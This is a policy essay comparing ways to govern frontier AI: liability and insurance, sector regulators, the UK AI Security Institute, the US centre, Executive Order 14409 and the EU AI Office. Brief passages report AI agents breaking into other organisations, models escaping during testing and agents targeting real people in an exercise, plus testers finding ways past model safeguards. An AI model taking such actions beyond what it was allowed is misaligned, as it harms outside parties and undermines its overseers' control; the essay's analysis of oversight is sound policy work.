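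Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for the accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers do enough checking to outweigh this effect. He thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, where customers put little pressure on the company. For frontier AI, he favours requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own together. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he isn't neutral, but he also describes critics' examples of insurers that charged too little to win business or encouraged clients to hide information.

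American nuclear power suggests how much insurance can cover. Reactor operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide roughly $16 billion for an accident. This is well short of $100 billion, and the government also licenses and inspects the reactors.

Criminal law can punish managers who would otherwise escape liability when their company goes bankrupt. With an offence of failing to prevent harm, like the one Australia's review suggested, prosecutors would not have to prove intent, which they must do under the main American hacking law. But without published standards, a developer might not learn which precautions counted as reasonable until its trial.

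### Where the law stands

In the United States, it is still unclear when a developer is liable for what its model does. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be or how to divide blame between them and the businesses that use their models. Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil cases when he testified at the September hearing. He argued that judges have adapted old principles of liability to new situations for centuries, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

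Courts have begun to treat some AI systems as products, which would make developers liable for defects. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a judge let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the point. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to pass responsibility to smaller companies, which can't test or repair the underlying model.

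Members of Congress have proposed several different answers:

- The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue over harm from AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It includes criminal as well as civil liability, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
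- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as a way to make lawsuits by third parties easier.
- A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead give developers some protection from lawsuits when licensed professionals use their products, according to PYMNTS.

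ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to give developers immunity from lawsuits if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their practices. The government would learn more about the risks, but developers would have less to lose from causing harm, so the exchange makes sense only if the audits are good.

The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but generally not purely financial losses. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, though courts can presume a defect in some cases.

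Better liability law would be worth having even alongside a strong regulator. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules set in advance can't cover every harm, because some harms appear only once people use a system in the real world. The victims of those harms will need compensation whatever the regulator did beforehand.

### Why a testing institute can't fix the incentive

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that governments should make safety profitable, and that the best way is a voluntary testing institute that tells companies and the public how well models' risks are controlled. Customers would then avoid untrustworthy models, giving developers a reason to improve them.

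Market pressure should work when customers care about the danger. A hospital will probably avoid a model that leaks patients' records. It has much less reason to avoid one that is excellent at reading scans but could help a stranger make a weapon. A test result showing that danger might even attract people who want to make one.

In the worked example, the developer didn't lack information, so it would still decline the precaution if an institute told it that the chance of disaster was 1 in 1,000. A binding rule would change its decision if the penalty for breaking the rule were higher than the cost of the precaution. If competitors had to obey the rule too, it would also remove the disadvantage of acting alone.

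Some American proposals would create rules of this kind. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. They were also considering letting the government block unsafe releases, with companies able to challenge those decisions in court. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits. Developers that didn't comply would face civil penalties.

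An institute without powers can still make rules and lawsuits work better. Its tests can help a regulator tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. If it has warned a developer in writing about a danger, the developer will find it much harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

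## Whether existing regulators could do the work

A binding safety rule needs someone to enforce it, but an existing regulator could do that. Britain has roughly 90 regulators, and some have dealt with AI for years. Its medicines regulator examines software that reads scans, and its financial regulators question banks about automated lending.

### The case against a new body

Most harm from AI depends on how the AI is used. An invented fact does no damage in a birthday poem but could kill someone in a drug chart. The danger depends on whether a nurse checks the dose, how soon anyone would notice the error and how ill the patient already is. A medicines regulator knows these things, while someone who tests frontier models probably doesn't.

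Much existing law applies to AI. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices under a law first passed in 1914, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. The company's software had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and staff had followed and searched some of them. The commission needed neither an AI law nor an AI agency to act, but it was slow. Rite Aid had used the system from 2012 to 2020, and the ban came three years after it stopped.

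A new agency could slow things further. A hospital that now satisfies one regulator would have to satisfy two, and they might disagree about the same software. The British government argued in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, that a new cross-sector AI regulator would bring "complexity and confusion" and probably conflict with the existing ones. It gave those regulators five principles to apply in their own fields, including safety, fairness and a way to challenge decisions. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, made a similar case that year in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, noting that US agencies can already recall dangerous cars, medical devices and consumer goods, whether or not they contain AI.

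People can favor relying on existing regulators without thinking that AI is safe. They may accept that the law has gaps but prefer to fill each one by extending the duties of the regulator already responsible for that area, as a legislature would by adding battery safety to the duties of the agency that crash-tests cars.

### Australia's National AI Plan

Australia tried relying on existing regulators for most of a year. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, called for a pause on economy-wide AI rules, including the guardrails, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a National AI Plan*. It wanted the government to check first where existing law fell short, and to write AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

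The government largely agreed, and dropped the guardrails when it published the plan on 2 December 2025. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this "a major reversal". In the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources described existing agencies and regulators as "best placed" to assess AI in their own sectors. The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medical devices, and the two main financial regulators would guide its use in banking and insurance. Online platforms would follow enforceable industry codes under an existing safety law. A Treasury review had found that consumers had the same protections for AI products as for any others, and that the rules needed only minor clarification.

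Relying on existing law meant relying partly on laws that ministers had yet to fix. According to Piper Alderman, the attorney-general had called the country's privacy legislation "not fit for the digital age", and the government was still reviewing its health rules when it published the plan.

The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* called the approach "a structural gamble" because ministers had not explained who would manage a risk that cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security at the same time. Each of those fields has an authority that is responsible only for its own part of the risk.

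Less than a year later, after the Medicare breach, the government announced a regulator. The plan to divide the work by sector was poorly suited to the breach because no Australian hospital, bank or department had deployed the agent. Under that plan, nobody was responsible for a company's internal experiment in another country. This was a failure of the arrangement, but it is little evidence of how well the medicines regulator was handling medical software.

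### One model in a hospital, a bank and a benefits office

To judge the disputed gap, suppose three British organisations use the same general-purpose model to summarise long documents. A hospital uses it for patients' records, a bank for customers' complaints and a benefits office for claimants' medical evidence. The model tends to skip details in the middle of a long file, so it leaves out one patient's allergy, one customer's bereavement and one claimant's second illness.

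| Where the model is used | Who oversees that use | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The Care Quality Commission, plus the medicines regulator if the software counts as a medical device | Make the hospital check its summaries or stop using the software |
| Bank | The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England | Make the bank improve its controls and compensate customers |
| Benefits office | No regulator of its own, but auditors, an ombudsman and tribunals | Criticise the department or overturn individual decisions |

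Some uses of AI can't be left to an existing regulator because there may not be one. In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute found that central government work such as administering benefits often has no direct regulator, and that recruitment and much of retail are in a similar position.

Even a good regulator sees only part of the problem. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a benefits office use the same faulty AI model, and each has its own regulator, which investigates after ten similar reports. If the fault led to four reports in each place, there would be twelve reports and no investigation. If the hospital's regulator did investigate, it could tell hospitals to check their summaries, but the bank and the benefits office would carry on as before. The regulator would also have no obvious way to make the developer repair the model or to find out whether the developer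 had known about the fault.

No sector regulator is responsible for an AI model before somebody puts it to use. In Britain, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A developer that sells a general-purpose model and disclaims any medical purpose can stay outside the medicines regulator's remit, even if thousands of doctors use it.

One partial remedy is the data-protection regulator, which covers all three organisations and can also pursue the developer over its handling of personal data. Another is the Treasury's power to designate a company as a critical supplier to the financial system, which lets the financial regulators make rules for it directly. Parliament could extend that arrangement to other sectors, but several regulators might then make rules for the same developer, and those rules could conflict. For example, a data-protection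 regulator may want a company to delete its records of conversations quickly, while a financial regulator wants them kept for years in case a customer complains.

Companies already face some overlapping rules. *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists five EU laws that could apply to an AI agent depending on what it does and who uses it, among them the AI Act and the rules on data protection and financial resilience. Opponents of a new agency can fairly argue that it might add a sixth set of rules. Whether it reduced the confusion would depend on whether the legislature took any powers away from the other regulators.

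The summarising fault is also a mild example. A model that helps someone break into computers causes harm outside any regulated use, so hospital inspectors have no reason to test for it.

### Three early proposals for an agency

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a new US federal body in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014). Separate agencies were dealing with drones, driverless cars and surgical robots, and each had to learn about robotics by itself. When some Toyota drivers reported that their cars had accelerated without warning, for example, the car-safety agency had to borrow engineers from NASA to find out whether the electronics were to blame. Calo's commission would mostly have advised other agencies, at least at first, and wouldn't have made rules.

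The shortage of experts is probably worse now. If the British government divided the AI Security Institute's specialists equally among the country's regulators, each would get about one. One specialist can explain a test result to colleagues but can't build a simulated company network, attack it with five models and check the results. Splitting up the team would make it much less useful.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer proposed an agency with more influence over developers, which would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be optional, but developers would face strict liability for harm caused by uncertified systems, while for certified systems they would be liable only if they had been negligent. This would give developers a reason to submit to testing without banning untested products. The scheme would work badly for the largest disasters,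 however, because the threat of liability does little to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages anyway.

Scherer also worried that regulators would struggle to find AI projects, because people scattered around the world could build a system with little visible equipment. That concern applies much less to frontier AI, whose developers are few and need enormous data centres, but it still applies to people who modify open-weight models at home.

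Andrew Tutt went furthest in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), which proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs. The agency would sort algorithms by how dangerous and how hard to understand they were, set standards for them, and require the riskiest to be approved before use. He argued that existing agencies and the courts would each see too little of the problem and act too late.

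The comparison with drugs is helpful up to a point. A company tests a drug for a named disease, so the regulator knows what counts as success, but a general-purpose model has no single use to test. An AI agency could reasonably check whether a model helps people make nerve agents. It couldn't approve the model for every document a hospital might use it to summarise, so the hospital's regulator would still need to oversee that use.

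All three proposals make a good case that somebody should be responsible for the technology itself, but a weaker case that it has to be a new organisation. The engineers in Calo's example came from an existing agency, and a legislature could give an existing regulator the duty to examine models and the money to hire a team.

### The British arrangement

Britain keeps its AI experts in the AI Security Institute, which tests models but can't order anyone to do anything. The sector regulators hold the enforcement powers, and they mostly don't test frontier models.

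One weakness of this is that the institute works by permission, and not only from companies. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting access to leading models, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told parliament on 12 October that after weeks of talks with the companies and the US government, the institute was testing the newest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, also set out several other measures:

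- Security staff would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to search government software for flaws. In two pilots it had found and dealt with 1,352 of them in 18 departments.
- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
- The government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords, to deal with AI risks to essential services.

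The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. No sector regulator would be the obvious one to lead the response. To address this risk, the government plans to bring together the institute, the NCSC and a government department, coordinating existing bodies instead of creating a new one.

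The bill is most relevant to who should enforce AI safety, because it updates cybersecurity duties that existing regulators enforce. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would settle much of the detail later, in secondary legislation.

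According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the bill through its customers. If an energy company relied on its model, for example, the developer could count as one of that company's critical suppliers.

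This is a clever way to close part of the gap without a new regulator, but it works through supply chains, and the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI hadn't supplied to anyone. The bill might still cover OpenAI because of its other products, though it isn't clear that officials could then inspect a model with no customers. The benefits office in the example would also remain outside the bill for now, like the government's other services.

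Smith has two objections of her own. One is that ministers would get broad discretion from a clause they introduced so late that parliament had little chance to examine it. This is a fair complaint about any power to inspect and punish, and it matters to the choice between old and new bodies because a government that proposes a new regulator normally has to explain in a bill what it is for, while one that adds powers to existing law can avoid much of that debate. The House of Commons did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still going through parliament later that week, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

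Her other objection is that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose access to them. She cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no such inspection powers at the time, so they can't explain the British figure. The EU's stricter law may explain part of the gap between Britain and the EU, but even the whole gap is four releases in a hundred.

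*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Someone would have to judge which systems pose such risks, and the institute is the only British body with much experience of doing so.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States gave the job of testing for one danger to agencies it already had. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the text published by the White House, the process has five steps:

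1. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lead work on classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and on the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy.
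4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government its early access of up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government together choose the other trusted partners, which then use the model to secure critical infrastructure before its general release.

Using existing agencies has clear advantages here. The NSA already employed people who understand cyberattacks and hold security clearances, and the administration could give it the task without waiting for Congress. Officials met the 60-day deadline for designing the scheme, whereas a new agency probably wouldn't have appointed a director in that time.

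The main criticism concerns the third step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody outside has both the expertise and the authority to catch a mistake. A dangerous model could be released without review if the threshold is too high, and the government would spend its time on harmless models if it is too low. Because the tests are secret, an outsider would see only a model going on sale in either case.

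The order softens this a little by making the director consult other officials, but they can't overrule the director, and they all work for the same president. The federation's remedy is to have research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments before cleared agencies make the final decision. These centres get their money from the government, not from AI developers, and already have secure buildings and suitable staff. They would be usefully independent of the companies but less independent of the NSA, because it belongs to the Defense Department, which sponsors several of the centres and would choose which ones took part.

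The fifth step has a similar problem, because the government has published no criteria for choosing who gets early access to a powerful model. A bank or power company with early access can fix its own weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that only a handful of companies attended when officials presented the framework. A firm that missed out can't tell whether it failed a sensible test or wasn't invited. The federation wants NIST to publish the criteria, which would reveal nothing about the classified tests.

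It is also debatable how voluntary the system is. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it voluntary in form but points to the substantial machinery it creates. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) goes further and calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The order rules out a mandatory licence, but a developer may not feel free to refuse a government that has other ways to act. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

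| | Britain | United States under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The AI Security Institute | Security agencies, led by the NSA |
| What they test for | Several kinds of severe risk | Cyber capabilities |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who can act on the results | Existing regulators, with wider powers if the bill passes | Existing agencies, under the powers they already have |
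| What the public sees | General findings | Neither the tests nor the framework |

Neither arrangement is likely to catch the model that skips the middle of long documents. The American tests look for hacking risks, so they would miss this fault, and it is too ordinary for an institute that concentrates on severe risks. Both countries have someone examining models for extreme dangers, but they leave everyday faults to sector regulators that can't easily examine the models.

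### A central unit that serves the regulators

A government could instead keep the existing regulators in charge and give them a shared team of experts. Australia's 2025 plan included a new institute for this purpose, with a budget of A$29.9 million according to CBA Newsroom's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025). The institute would study the dangers that come from how developers build and train a model, as well as the harm people suffer when somebody uses it. It would share its findings with the regulators, who would report gaps in the law back to it.

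In the example, the hospital's overseer would send its four reports to the unit, and the bank's overseer would send its own. The unit would notice that the complaints involved the same model, test it on long documents and find that it skipped the middle of them. It would then warn every regulator whose sector used the model, including those that had received no complaints. Each regulator would decide what to do in its own sector, since a missing detail matters more in a patient's record than in the minutes of a meeting.

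This would address the shortage of experts and the scattered evidence at a modest cost, and leave each decision with people who know the sector. But the unit would depend on regulators for reports, and the benefits office has no regulator to send any. The unit also couldn't make the developer repair the model. A legislature could fix the first problem with a duty to report. To fix the second, it would have to give the unit or another body legal power over developers, and a unit with that power would be close to being a regulator.

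CAISI's national security taskforce is a narrower version in the United States. Its members from other agencies can take part in the centre's tests and comment on the results. NIST said in May 2026 that developers often gave the centre models with reduced safeguards or none, so officials from the other agencies can learn from tests they could not have arranged alone. However, the taskforce offers little to officials who regulate hospitals or lending.

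### What regulators can do now

A central unit is useful only if the regulators can act on its advice. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the early industrial revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports Narayan's argument for expert institutions, but the inspectors had the right to enter mills, and his institute has no equivalent right.

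Some sector regulators can already oversee AI in their own fields. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. Most of them help doctors interpret medical images, a fixed task that a regulator can check against cases where the diagnosis is known. The FDA's record is therefore good evidence that an experienced regulator can oversee AI built for one purpose, but weaker evidence that it could oversee a chatbot that can discuss anything.

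Other regulators are much less prepared. Mhairi Aitken, David Leslie and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, interviewed British regulators for *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022) and found that their readiness varied widely. They recommended that their own institute host a shared hub of expertise, much like the central unit. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills. Divided equally among 90 regulators, that would give each about £110,000, enough to employ one good engineer for perhaps a year. That May, the House of Commons science committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient.

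The American order has the same weakness. It instructs the Treasury and the security agencies to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, but it provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request any in its 2027 budget. An agency that takes on such a job without extra funds has to take staff from other work.

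## Whether a dedicated government body does the job better

A dedicated body can be as short of money and influence as the agencies it is meant to improve on. The third premise says that it would do better than the alternatives at an acceptable cost, and this is hard to test, because the oldest of these bodies is only three years old and no country has tried two systems side by side. But it is possible to check whether the existing bodies have what they need, and whether anything has become safer because of them. Six criteria cover most of this:

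- access: whether the body can examine the models it needs to see, including unreleased ones
- staff: whether it employs people who can find what a developer missed
- money: whether it can pay for those people and their computing power
- independence: whether companies or ministers can bend its findings
- power: whether it can make a developer change or delay a model, or persuade someone who can
- effect: whether models are safer than they would have been without it

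An institute's funding, independence and skilled staff matter only if they help it make AI models safer.

### Money, staff and access

Congress gives the American centre, CAISI, $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it is also spending half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. According to the article, the British institute has almost six times that funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million.

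Still, the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that month, and said it had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

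On paper, the centre had good people and promises of access from five of the most important American developers. Its main problems in 2026 were with its own government.

### The American centre in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the centre, but he was out within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.

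His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In early November the centre still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who runs its parent agency, NIST, was doing both jobs.

In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the president's new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that some officials thought the order gave other agencies work that the centre was already doing.

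The centre was still publishing some of its work in July, when it and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited that assessment in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in August. He complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although President Trump had told it to study them in his own AI plan. By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

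Officials had some reason for caution, since they worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. That concern justifies keeping the details of certain tests secret, but it is a poor reason to withhold a general finding that a model's safeguards are weak. The British institute routinely publishes such findings. In June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, because its reports help outside researchers and warn American businesses about insecure Chinese models (Budd, 2026).

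According to Transformer, the centre also had little influence on the biggest decisions of the year, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, but a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome. Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources, and its main funder also pays for AI safety work, so it may be inclined to think the centre deserved a larger role.

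### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political staff could now soften or bury findings that would embarrass AI companies. Others argue that being closer to the president would give the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

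The argument for more weight has merit, because independence does little good if nobody with power reads the results, and the centre had been close to that position. The British institute also benefits from being close to the top of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and few people consider this improper.

The British arrangement is public, however, and the institute still publishes its findings. An informal reporting line leaves no record of who asked for what. If the centre briefed the White House openly and NIST kept the right to publish, the president would get the advice without controlling what everyone else learns. No such arrangement seems to have been agreed, and the centre gained a White House connection in the same year it stopped publishing.

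### The bill to put the centre into law

No law currently requires the US government to have such a centre. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would require one, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 figure. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment and admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount.

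An authorisation allows Congress to spend up to a certain sum, but a separate spending bill has to provide the money each year. The authorisation bill would make the centre harder to abolish and perhaps easier to recruit for, because an engineer is more likely to leave a well-paid job for an office that should still exist in three years.

The bill would do less about the failures of 2026. According to Transformer, it would let the centre do roughly what it already does, with more stability and a little more money. Developers could still refuse to hand over a model, and the president's advisers could still ignore the results. The separate Great American AI Act draft would go further by moving the centre out of NIST and having it license the auditors that large developers would have to hire.

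### What developers changed after British tests

The UK institute can't approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye explains, so its effect on safety depends on what developers do with its findings. Most of the evidence about how developers use those findings comes from the developers themselves.

In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, changes in enforcement or extra training for the systems that block dangerous requests. Anthropic said around the same time that government testers had found a general way past its safeguards, and that it had restructured them as a result. OpenAI also credited the American centre with finding two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could have let someone take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them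 within one business day.

Transformer found that the more recent safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered and none that the American centre discovered.

Developers have an obvious motive to appear responsive, but they are probably telling the truth about specific repairs, since the institute knows what it reported and could contradict them. It might hesitate, though, to embarrass a company whose permission it needs for the next test. The institute also found that some models' safeguards became much harder to defeat between 2024 and 2025, which fits the developers' account. But the companies were also doing their own work on safeguards, so the institute can't take credit for all of that improvement. It could strengthen the evidence by retesting each repair and publishing the results.

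Even a confirmed repair doesn't show how much the institute added, because the developer might have found the same flaw a week later. Comparing the flaws that each finds independently gives an estimate, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a developer finds 30 flaws in a model, the institute independently finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The institute has contributed the 10 flaws that the developer missed. It also caught a third of the developer's 30. If it catches a third of all flaws, its 20 imply that the model has about 60. The two teams have found 40 of these, so an attacker could still find about 20 others.

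The true number would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the subtle ones. Ministers would still learn far more from this than from a list of successful tests. The institute and the developers already have the two lists, but they don't seem to have published the overlap.

The institute has also done some harm. After its agents targeted real people and organisations during an exercise in July 2026, it admitted that it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. Eastern Eye reports that the institute suspended further tests of Mythos and reported itself to the data-protection regulator. That was the right response, and it was possible partly because another body oversees the institute.

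### The powers of the EU's AI Office

Britain and the United States rely on cooperation, while the EU can use compulsion. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a set of powers that escalate:

1. The office can demand documents and information, including how a developer trained and tested a model.
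2. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access that may include the source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

A developer can also offer commitments, which the European Commission can make legally binding. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

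The office has announced using only the first of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about how they manage systemic risk. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have forced any developer to give it access to a model, ordered a change or imposed a fine under these rules.

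The most important requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. A body that relied on voluntary cooperation could only have asked the companies again.

It isn't certain that the law covers what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two cases as a test of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the office can't pursue a company over an internal test. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that arise from developing them, and its exemption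 doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A break-in at a real company arguably counts as such testing, though OpenAI didn't intend it to be.

If the lawyers are right, the world's strongest AI regulator may have no authority over the stage when the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

The office is also small for its task. The unit that evaluates these models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends at least 160 by 2030. The unit can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, and people who work for developers can report violations through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That channel might be more useful than many extra inspectors, because an employee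 can see an internal experiment that the office doesn't know about. The Italian politician Brando Benifei complained that in July the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Legal right since August 2026 |
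| Resources | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus part of a loan | 36 people in the evaluation unit |
| Place in government | Inside a ministry | Inside a ministry, with an informal line to the White House | Inside the Commission, the EU's executive |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines |
| Known effect on models | Developers report fixing flaws it found | OpenAI reported fixing flaws it found | None published yet |

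The British institute has the best-documented effect on models, although it has no legal powers. This does not show that legal powers are useless, because the institute had almost three years' head start on the body that has them, which has not yet had time to show an effect. The institute also looks for flaws that developers usually want to fix anyway. Legal powers matter when a fix would be expensive or would delay a launch, and there is no public case of the institute persuading a developer to give up a profitable model.

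### Regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, which can happen without bribery. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its safety checks, because they know the aircraft best and the agency can't afford an equivalent staff of its own.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The company made the software much more powerful during development, and important FAA staff did not learn the full extent of the change. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

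An AI safety body could easily come to favour the few companies it oversees, because it would recruit from them and often lose staff back to them. When the Commerce Department renamed the American centre, NIST (2025) described its role as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government". That role is useful, but it gives the centre a reason to keep those companies happy.

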